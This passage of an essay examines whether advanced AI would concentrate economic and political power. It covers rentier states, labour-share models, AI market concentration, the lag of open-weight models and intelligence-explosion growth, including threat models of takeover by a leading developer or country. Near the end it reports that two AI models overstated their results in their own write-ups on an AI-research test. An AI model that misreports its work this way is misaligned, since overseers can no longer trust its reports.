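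This is good news for people in established democracies, and it counts against a crude version of premise 1. A government can get a large income from sources other than its people's work and still answer to them. Guyana, a much newer oil producer, may be another example. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find that oil has not fundamentally transformed Guyana's politics the way believers in the resource curse would expect.

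But Norway still depends heavily on its people. Oil supplies about 30% of the state's revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia, and nearly everything else in the country depends on people going to work. Wiens and colleagues also have no evidence about a democracy that depends almost entirely on natural resources, because every country in their most dependent group was a dictatorship. Nobody knows what would happen to Norway if machines supplied 90% of the state's revenue and also replaced the police.

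Oil also differs from AI, as Drago and Laine recognise. Oil gives a ruler another source of money but leaves his people able to do work worth taxing, whereas they expect AI and robots to remove the need for people altogether. In the worked example, an oil ruler would still gain 48 from services that cost him 30, so he ought to build the schools. If he doesn't, he must have some other reason. Perhaps he is too rich to bother about the extra 18, his country has few industries that could employ the graduates, or he is afraid of educated subjects. The studies of oil therefore test what happens when a ruler has other money, but not what happens when his people have little to add. Automation might both give him other money and leave his people with little to add, which could make its effect stronger than that of oil, but we can't tell from the evidence on oil how much stronger.

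Two dictatorships with oil show how much room is left for fear and choice. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed desperately poor while the president's circle took the money. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did. (*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to square with these figures.)

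Drago and Laine accept this explanation but don't find it very reassuring. A government with very good surveillance and armed drones would have less reason to fear revolt, and a ruler who provides clinics because he fears the people can close them once that fear is gone.

### Would the vote be enough?

The best reason to doubt the pessimists is that institutions often outlive the conditions that produced them. Retired people no longer work or serve in the army, yet governments in most democracies pay them large pensions that politicians are afraid to cut. The pensions survive because retired people vote, and because courts and habit protect what they were promised. If most of the population became, in effect, pensioners, they would make up an even larger share of voters.

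One reply is that today's pensioners live among workers, who expect to retire themselves and would object if the state let their parents starve. If everyone were a pensioner, they would have no such allies. Kulveit and colleagues add that elections could survive but matter less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means, until neither they nor the voters were making the important decisions. A government could also roll back civil liberties more easily once it had stopped relying on people's cooperation. This is speculation, but no single step is far-fetched.

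Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests who might want to take such steps. In a country where the owners of the machines fund the transfers everyone else lives on, the owners have a reason to want fewer voters, or voters with less power. They may not think it worth a fight if the transfers cost them 1% of their income, but they might at 50%. Voting for larger transfers could therefore make people's voting power less secure.

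Bargaining power may never have been the main cause of democracy. In Ross's own results, richer countries tend to be more democratic, and a country's region and past are also strongly associated with how democratic it is. Many countries became democracies in the 1980s and 1990s partly because their neighbours did. If wealth leads people to expect a say in government, AI should make democracy safer by making countries richer.

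That depends on how a country gets rich. Some theorists of democracy think that wealth helps democracy through the changes it usually brings, such as more education and more specialised jobs, and that oil wealth does not bring those changes. Kulveit and colleagues make a related point about South Korea and Taiwan. Dictatorships there invested in schooling and the rule of law, and about two generations later both were democracies. A country that grew rich from AI while its schools decayed might look more like Kuwait. Even so, the evidence supports a weaker claim than premise 1. Rulers' need for people has helped keep power spread out, and its loss would probably help dictators last, but it is unknown whether it would bring down an old democracy.

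Another reason for hope is that, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) puts it, people will keep the power "to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI", and they could use it to help those who lose their jobs. If tens of millions of voters were unemployed, they might also slow automation down. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming, explicitly or not, that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose their power.

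Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to defend themselves as the tobacco industry did, by spending money to influence politicians and public opinion. Drago and Laine add that a country which taxes its AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind countries that don't. This would matter more to a country in an arms race than to one whose basic income costs 1% of its revenue. *Position* proposes taxing the use of AI now, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. An early tax would at least set a precedent while workers can still strike for it, but a later parliament could repeal it once strikes no longer caused much disruption.

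## Whether the owners of AI would take most of the income

How much a tax on AI could raise depends on how much of a country's income goes to the people who own the machines. Hinton thinks they will take most of the gains, and in 2025 he also predicted that most people would become poorer. The second prediction does not follow from the first. Economists call the part of national income that pays for work the labour share, and the rest goes to the owners of capital, which includes machines, buildings, software and compute. The labour share in rich countries has long been around 60%. If it fell to 10% while the economy grew tenfold, workers as a group would earn two-thirds more than before.

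### How easily machines replace workers

How the labour share changes as machines accumulate depends largely on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines. If wages rise 1% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, σ is 2. If they use only 0.5% more, σ is 0.5.

Economists often describe output with this formula:

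Y = (K^r + L^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. In a competitive market, a machine or a worker earns what one more would add to output, so capital's share of income is K^r / (K^r + L^r). Suppose the workforce stays at L = 1 while K rises from 1 to 100.

With σ = 2, r is ½. The square root of 100 is 10, so output rises from 4 to 11², or 121. Owners get 110 of that and workers get 11, up from 2. With σ = 0.5, r is −1, and most of the output goes to workers instead. Owners have 100 times as many machines but earn only about 4% of what they used to, because most of the machines have nobody to run them.

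| σ | Output | Capital's share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.99 | 50% → 1% | 0.25 → 0.98 |
| 2 | 4 → 121 | 50% → 91% | 2 → 11 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 2 → 101 | 50% → 99% | 1 → 1 |

(The rows start from different levels of output, so only the changes within each row are meaningful.)

Adding machines never reduces wages in this formula, even when a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker. For most people to become poorer, as Hinton predicts, technology itself has to change so that machines take over nearly everything employers now pay people to do.

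In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates of σ from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. But those studies covered hammers, lorries and ordinary software, all of which need people to use them, so their estimates can't be used to predict σ for machines that work without people.

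### When wages fall

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task a human can. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine would need for each. Machines can do the tasks below a threshold that rises as AI improves, and only people can do those above it. The economy needs all the tasks, so a shortage in one holds back the others.

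When machines are plentiful, the tasks that only people can do limit production, and people earn a lot for doing them. But if the range of tasks machines can do grows faster than firms build machines, there are too few machines to do them all. Displaced workers then do some of those tasks too, and each earns only as much as a machine doing the same work.

At the start of Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines can do 61% of tasks, there are 4.6 units of capital per worker, and the wage is about 1.4. If capital stayed at that level, the wage would fall to 0.5 by the time machines could do 82% of tasks, even though only people could do the other 18%. With ten times as much capital, the wage would not fall to 0.5 until machines could do 98% of tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and the building of machines.

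They simulate four scenarios. If automation continues at its historical pace, output and wages both grow by roughly 2% a year. Two other scenarios take their timing from Hinton's 2023 estimate of five to 20 years. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before then. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. The economy eventually grows by 18% a year, and almost all the income goes to owners. In the remaining scenario, AI rapidly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, but they start to recover in about the ninth year, once firms have built enough machines to make workers scarce again. Wages can therefore fall even without full automation, as *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also notes.

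Some variations on the model are worse for workers. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages eventually collapse even at the historical pace of automation. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars may earn more and more while most people's work loses its value. That version comes closest to Hinton's prediction. But if people insist on humans in roles such as judge or priest, enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines can do all work.

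Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages, though not about the labour share. In his model, no one can earn more than the cost of the compute that would replace them. Compute keeps growing while the number of people does not, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Yet total wages end up higher than before AGI. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so the rest of the economy must pay them at least that much.

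This guarantee covers only what workers could produce unaided, because Restrepo's economy before AGI has no compute or other capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, an unaided worker produces 0.5, and wages collapse to exactly that level. Today's workers earn more than they could produce unaided because they use machines, which usually belong to someone else. People who left for a zone without AGI would have to outbid AI companies for machines, land and energy. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other resources are scarce, although he expects AGI to help make more of them available.

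His end point may also be a long way off. He cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21 operations a second, and he puts a human brain at 10^15 to 10^18. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 8,000 times the capacity of those computers. But AI may do many jobs with much less computation than a brain uses, so we can't predict a date from this comparison.

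### Could owners take nearly everything?

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because, when σ (the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor) is below 1, owners who accumulate capital drive down their own returns and push up wages. They expect this correction to stop once robots can produce goods without workers.

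Trammell and Patel think income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of 0.95 if everybody then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. A coefficient of 0 means that everyone has the same income, and 1 means that one person has it all. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing past 0.95, because the rich save more and some of the best investments are open only to them. In the United States, private companies' share of corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

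Poor people and countries would also find it hard to catch up, because a person could no longer get rich by working and a poor country could no longer grow by giving its workers better equipment. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes the starkest version of this fear, in which people who own AI shares at the right moment stay rich forever and people who start with no capital stay poor forever.

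Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share of income can rise without approaching 100%. People will keep building machines only while the return covers the machines' loss of value and compensates savers for waiting. Rapid progress makes chips obsolete quickly, so they might lose 30% of their value each year. If savers also want 3%, a new machine must earn at least 33% a year, however many machines already exist. If the return drops below that, the stock of machines stops growing, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

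In Korinek and Suh's model, growth under full automation depends heavily on how much capital produces and how quickly it loses value. They assume that capital produces 50% of its own value each year and loses 10%, and that savers require a 4% return. The economy then grows at half of what is left, which is 18%. If capital loses 30% of its value instead, growth falls to 8%. If it also produces only 30% of its value, growth stops. Nobody knows what self-building factories would earn, so Albrecht is right to call a zero labour share an extreme case. But a country would still change enormously if owners took 80% of its income.

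### What stays scarce

Machines can also become so plentiful that they are cheap. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) relays two thought experiments in which capital's share of income falls to zero. In one, people always remain necessary, so they get nearly all the income. In the other, AI replaces people perfectly but becomes so abundant that, like air, it has no price. These are warnings against hasty reasoning rather than forecasts, but they show that owning a lot of something does not guarantee a large income.

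Human service is an obvious candidate to stay scarce. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell gives an example in which people care much more about machine-made goods than about human service. Their satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human service. Machine-made goods can therefore provide up to ten units of satisfaction, and human service at most one. If L stays at 1 and prices match what the last unit is worth to buyers, human service gets 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. The share rises because consumers eventually have nearly all the machine-made goods they could want, so they spend more of their money on human services such as concerts.

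Trammell doesn't expect people to end up spending most of their income on human service, because they keep inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia a thousand years ago might have predicted that, once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend everything on singers. Instead, people bought cars and smartphones. They could also spend the money on beautiful beaches, weapons, and research into new products. Watching a human performer also takes time that people could spend on better machine-made entertainment. He concludes that the demand for human service will probably slow the fall in the labour share but not reverse it.

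In June 2026, Patel interviewed Trammell together with Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, who thinks performers are a misleading example. Software might do all of a doctor's paperwork and most of the diagnosis, and patients might still pay extra for a person to explain the result. In one of Imas's experiments, people offered real money for art prints, and they offered much more for a unique print if a person had made it. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, while the price of the AI-made print did not change. A strong taste for human work may therefore depend on feeling a connection with the person who did it. Imas says economists lack the data to predict how many jobs such preferences would preserve.

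Competition can also pass the gains on to buyers. Trammell and Patel point out that most of the growth brought by railways went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried, rather than to the railways' owners. Computing has followed a similar pattern. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. AI may be changing this. Patel told his guests that an Nvidia H100 chip cost more to rent in 2026 than it had three years earlier, when the world had much less compute. In any case, cheap goods help only people who have some income to spend.

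### Shares, taxes and public money

A falling labour share would matter much less if everyone owned shares. But in 2023, according to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of American households held 54% of household-owned shares in public companies, and the next 9% held another 39%. The poorer half held 1%. If that half's share of national income fell from 15% to the 1% it would receive as shareholders, the economy would have to grow fifteenfold before that half was as well off as it had been. At 18% growth a year, that would take about 16 years.

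Trammell and Patel want a steep tax on capital, and they think all countries would have to cooperate on it, because robot factories could move almost anywhere. A tax on land and natural resources would not drive anything abroad, but those resources earn only about 5% of world income. Albrecht objects that a tax on capital would hurt workers even if every country imposed it, because savers who get less than they want after tax will build fewer machines, and wages will fall. This is a serious problem while most people still live on wages, but it matters much less in the world Trammell and Patel describe, where wages are a tiny part of income and the tax pays for what everyone else lives on. They admit that the tax would slow growth.

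In *Google AI Expert Warns of Massive Uptick in Productivity Growth*, written soon after Hinton left Google, the economist Dean Baker objected to Hinton's worries about jobs. Baker argued that if AI can do so much work, it will hold down prices and make it easy to support a growing number of pensioners. He added that any increase in inequality will come from rules that governments can change, such as patents and copyright. Bill Gates, for example, would not be very rich if all Microsoft software were free.

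Baker is right that a country with soaring productivity can afford its pensioners. It is less certain that the money would reach them, because the United States funds Social Security, its state pension, mainly with a tax on wages. In the example with σ = 2, wages rise more than fivefold, so revenue from the tax would too. In Korinek and Suh's collapse, wages fall by almost two-thirds while the economy booms, and the government would need to tax something else. Baker's point about patents also applies better to software than to data centres, which would still have owners even if every AI model were free.

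All these arguments concern an AI that does a great deal. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add no more than 0.66% to productivity over ten years. He multiplied his estimate of the share of tasks for which firms could profitably use AI, about 4.6%, by the cost savings he expected on those tasks, about 14%. Gains that small could hardly transform anyone's income, though he still expected AI to widen the gap between capital and labour income. His method is reasonable, but his estimate is out of date because he relied on studies of early chatbots and coding assistants, and AI has become far more capable since then.

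### Incomes, jobs and fortunes in 2026

Economists disagree about whether the labour share has begun to fall. Trammell and Patel note that capital's share recently reached 44% in American businesses outside farming, but is lower and steadier in the economy as a whole. Imas told Patel that one analysis found no fall in the labour share when the accounting rules are kept constant.

There was also little sign of mass unemployment by mid-2026. Imas said that the share of prime-age Americans with jobs was higher than at any time except around 2000. Even in software, where he would most expect job losses, companies were still hiring junior developers, though more slowly than the earlier trend would suggest. He suspected that some companies blamed AI for ordinary layoffs, or even laid people off to look modern. In January, *'Godfather of AI' says the technology will create massive unemployment*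 (Ma, 2026) reported that layoffs had not spiked, but that there was mounting evidence of fewer openings for recent graduates.

In 2025, Hinton himself gave a reason why faster workers might keep their jobs. If doctors became five times as efficient, he said, people could have five times as much health care for the same price, and they would want it. A person who answers letters of complaint is in a weaker position, because cheaper replies do not make people complain five times as often. Judging by the employment figures, many jobs have so far been more like the doctor's, or employers have been slow to automate them. We cannot tell from these figures what will happen when AI can do the whole job.

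*Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the richest 1% of American households held 32.5% of the nation's wealth in the second quarter of 2026, the most since the Federal Reserve's series began in 1989. The poorer half held 2.3%. But the top 1% already held 30.9% at the end of 2024, up from 22.8% in 1989, so most of the increase came before the latest boom.

Two stock listings in 2026 created or revealed huge fortunes. Elon Musk became the first trillionaire when SpaceX, his rocket company, which also develops AI, went public in June. In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. At the end of the first day of trading, its roughly 5,300 founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion, or about $82 million each on average. The poorest third of American households, some 45 million families, had $432 billion between them, or less than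 $10,000 each. The shares fell by 8.5% the next day, which brought the value of the founders' and employees' shares below the families' total.

These fortunes show that investors expect AI companies to make and keep very large profits, but not that the profits will come or that the money came out of anyone's wages. Investors' expectations can change quickly, as when the company's value moved by tens of billions of dollars overnight. Many of the people who gained were employees with rare skills whom the company had paid partly in shares, though their children could inherit the shares without having the skills.

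### From wealth to rule

Wealth on this scale still depends on the state. *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, lists their unstated assumptions, including that everyone will respect private property indefinitely, however large the fortunes become. The owners of AI need courts to recognise their shares and police to protect their data centres. A government that can provide these can usually tax the owners as well. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, since governments will no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work.

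They also doubt that people must lose their political power along with their jobs. They argue that power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed for production, and that a society could deliberately keep some power widely spread, much as office workers go to the gym because their jobs no longer keep them fit. The ability to destroy things seems a poor foundation for democracy, because any government would have good reason to disarm the few people who could make a dangerous virus.

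Imas also worries about people depending on government payments, and sees an advantage in giving everyone capital of their own. A government might find it harder to confiscate shares than to cut a payment, but it could do either if nobody could stop it.

To rule, the owners of AI would have to keep the state's protection while escaping its control. They would also have to act together, although they compete and want different things from the government. Political donations might win them lower taxes, but other rich people donate too, and a later government could raise taxes again. The owners would have much more power over a government that relied on their AI and had few suppliers to choose from. A government with five suppliers could punish one and buy from another, but a government with only one might not dare to punish it.

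## Whether a few companies or states would hold the best AI

In December 2026, a government that wanted the best AI on sale could choose between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American companies. If it fell out with all three, it could download a Chinese model that was some months behind and run it on its own computers. Premise 2, that few will control the best AI, is already true in that only three companies sell it. But they compete with one another, and others are close behind.

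The number of leading developers can change quickly. When *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) first described the market in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, together had 69% of the generative AI market. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

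### What pushes the market towards a few companies

A developer pays most of the cost of a model before anyone uses it. The compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million, and spending on compute for frontier models had been roughly tripling every year. Running a copy costs little by comparison. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a company with 100 million subscribers can recover that by charging each $10, while a company with five million has to charge $200. The larger company can undercut the smaller one or spend more on its next model.

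Suppose developers together earn $60 billion a year after paying to run their models, and each must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support six developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples and those earnings double, it can support only four. If the earnings quadruple instead, it can support eight. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

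AI researchers want to work where they can train the largest models, so companies recruit them by offering access to compute, and newcomers have to pay more to hire them away. Universities also have trouble competing for them. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

Data gives established companies a smaller advantage. Google can train on YouTube videos, and every developer learns something from its users' conversations. Websites may also block a newcomer from collecting their text. By 2024, 79% of American news sites were blocking the programs that OpenAI used to do this. But user conversations are not the main source of improvement in models. And if each extra batch of data helps less than the last, a company that is behind gains more from new data than the leader does.

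AI models also lack the network effects that did most to make social networks into monopolies. People join Facebook because their friends are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing when someone else signs up. Users can leave fairly easily, although many stay out of habit.

Prices have fallen fast as a result. OpenAI cut the cost of producing a given amount of text with its GPT-4 models by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading companies were barely covering their running costs. Low prices are good for customers, but they do not show that the market will stay competitive. Many online platforms lost money for years in similar price wars, until most gave up and the survivors raised their profits.

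### The bottlenecks behind the models

The companies that train models depend on suppliers that have far fewer competitors than the companies themselves. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which regulators use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. Two firms with half the market each give an index of 5,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

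| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

American regulators treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, and both models and cloud computing do. These two scores somewhat understate concentration because the index measures each layer separately, while Google designs chips, rents out computers and trains models. A developer can also depend on a rival, as OpenAI did in 2024, when Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider and was developing competing models.

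The makers of packaging and lithography machines could stop almost anyone from building frontier AI, but they could not easily build it themselves. Akimitsu argues that the main danger is a cut in supply. A higher price would hardly matter, because each of these inputs is a small part of the final cost. Competition authorities can do little, since most of the bottlenecks are under foreign or state control. Governments therefore fight over them with export controls and subsidies.

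These bottlenecks give a few states a veto, but no state controls all of them. A Dutch company is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, most advanced packaging takes place in Taiwan, and China produces almost all the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. A country that wanted to keep frontier AI to itself would need the others to go on supplying it, which offers some protection for now. But Akimitsu finds that mineral reserves are much more widely spread than refineries, which suggests that a determined government could build its own refineries in time.

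### How far behind the imitators are

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. The lag between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones roughly measures how long a leading developer can keep an ability to itself.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many tests into one index. On that index, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the frontier between January and May 2026. This figure counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model when the data don't show a clear difference between them. If the open model has to score higher, the average lag is six months. The lag may be shorter for the newest models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot was 93 days behind the frontier and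 Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Other tests suggest a longer lag. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more.

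How far China seems to trail the United States in AI depends on the test, as the reaction to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July showed. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Moonshot released K3 ten weeks later, and it rivalled the best American models on important tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat them at one kind of web programming. But Amodei was talking about hacking, and the British and American governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models in that area. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured a lag at the lower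 end of Amodei's range for a different Chinese model.

In hacking, however, the gap between open-weight models and the frontier had narrowed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

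Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, whereas the open models of summer 2026 could do many of the coding jobs that had made Anthropic rich. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that closed models held the top four places in one widely used ranking in September, and open models the next four. At least six developers, including Moonshot, Amazon and GLM's maker, Z.ai, had models within about seven months of the frontier on at least one measure.

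However, a person who downloads a model does not get a data centre to run it on. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that frontier performance reaches models small enough for a home computer within about a year. The computer's owner can then run one capable assistant, while a large company can run millions. For many purposes, including most of those that raise concerns about power, the number of copies matters as much as the quality of each.

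### Whether the imitators can keep up

The imitators also lack compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the compute might compete.

A developer with less money could invent better methods, but that takes experiments, which use most of a developer's compute, and the richest companies can also pay for the best researchers. Copying is easier, and several rivals had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing the first one. But the leaders can copy too, especially from rivals who publish their models, and even an imitator who understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it.

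Training on the leader's output, known as distillation, is the most promising of the three. A developer asks a frontier model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute an imitator needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

Imitators therefore depend on the leaders' willingness to sell access to their models. A company that kept its best model to itself would lose revenue, but rivals could no longer train on the model's answers. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to do this more often as AI becomes useful for AI research, and think that some of the most advanced systems may never be released outside the company that built them.

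Nobody outside the companies knows how far their unreleased models are ahead of the public ones. Companies have to test a new model before they sell it, so they always have it for some time before the public does. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public test results, so it warns that it may be underestimating how far open-weight models lag. If a company's best private model were four months ahead of the best public one, an open-weight model four months behind the best public model would be eight months behind the private one.

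Governments also affect the gap. American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese developers can buy, although some smuggle chips or rent them abroad. The American government also helps decide who gets access to the newest American models. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* describes the government's approach as unpredictable and reports that this has driven some customers to Chinese models.

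### How a small lead could become a large one

A lead of a few months matters little while progress is steady, but it could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that might result when AI does the research that improves AI. Korinek and Vipra describe the first stage, in which a company with better AI than its rivals makes faster progress on its next model, which then helps it build the one after.

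Imagine two economies, one with an output of 10 and the other with an output of 8. If both grow by the same percentage every year, the first will always be 1.25 times as large as the second. Now suppose that a larger economy also grows at a faster rate, because it can put more AI to work on research:

dY/dt = 0.01Y²

The larger economy starts with an output of 10 and grows at 10% a year at first, while the smaller starts at 8 and grows at 8%. Output Y after t years is given by 1/Y(t) = 1/Y(0) − 0.01t. After nine years, the larger economy's output is 1/(0.1 − 0.09), or 100, and the smaller's is 1/(0.125 − 0.09), or about 28.6. The ratio between them has risen from 1.25 to 3.5.

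The smaller economy stays two and a half years behind the larger one. It reaches 10 after two and a half years and then repeats the larger one's growth, but the same delay produces a wider gap in size as growth speeds up. Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of the tasks they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If the length doubled every month instead, the same delay would mean they could handle tasks 21 times as long.

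Growth might not speed up in this way. If the difficulty of making discoveries rises faster than research effort, a lead shrinks. The table compares three rules under which the larger economy initially grows at 10% a year.

| Rule | Larger economy after 9 years | Smaller economy after 9 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| dY/dt = 0.316√Y (growth slows with size) | 21.0 | 18.1 | 1.16 |
| dY/dt = 0.1Y (constant rate) | 24.6 | 19.7 | 1.25 |
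| dY/dt = 0.01Y² (growth speeds up with size) | 100 | 28.6 | 3.5 |

The last rule cannot hold for long, because it makes the larger economy infinite in the tenth year. Something would run short first, perhaps energy or chips. The dispute is over how large a lead the front runner could build by then.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that research could speed up enormously. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, and improvements made after the main training add perhaps another factor of three. Multiplying these gives a gain of about 40 times a year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse describe more cautiously as over 30. The world's total research effort, by comparison, grows by less than 5% a year.

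Growth like this would be hard to notice at first. Suppose human researchers do 100 units of work a year, AI does one, and AI's contribution grows tenfold each year. Total research rises from 101 units to 110 after one year, 200 after two, and 1,100 after three. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress could happen in less than ten years, and one of the dangers they list is takeover by whoever controls superintelligence.

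Multiplying these rates does not by itself give the leader a growing advantage. If every developer's AI improved 30-fold each year, the ratio between them would stay the same, as in the table's middle row. For the leader's advantage to grow, as in the bottom row, better AI must make AI improve faster, and the leader must keep most of the benefit. Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leaders' most intelligent tools, which would leave the leaders with less of that benefit.

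Tom Davidson applied similar reasoning to countries in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (August 2025). He argues that once AI can replace human workers, one country could grow until it produced nearly all the world's output without conquering anybody. The country would not need a large initial lead if growth kept accelerating and its inventions spread slowly.

This is possible in principle, but the calculation assumes that the smaller economy never buys a machine from the larger one, steals a design or hires away an engineer. The leader would also need foreign lithography machines and minerals, at least for the first few years, and the countries supplying them could ask for a share of its AI in return. A country with only a few months' lead would have to use it to build factories and mines before its rivals had the same software.

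### Whether AI can do the research yet

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 could choose experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same separate coding agent ran them throughout. Compared with the best attempt at each task by 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

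If experiments use most of a developer's compute, Opus 5.5's skill at using compute well could speed up research. But imitators can rent Opus 5.5 too, and it might help them more, because a developer with little compute has more reason to use it well. The leader pulls ahead only if it has something better that it does not sell, or enough extra compute to make more use of the same skill.

The same month, Epoch AI reported a much less impressive result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

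These findings are compatible. Choosing a good next experiment within a set task is easier than devising a new method, and a model might do the first very well but the second poorly. A company could gain a good deal of speed from the easier skill alone, but an intelligence explosion that left human researchers behind would need both skills.

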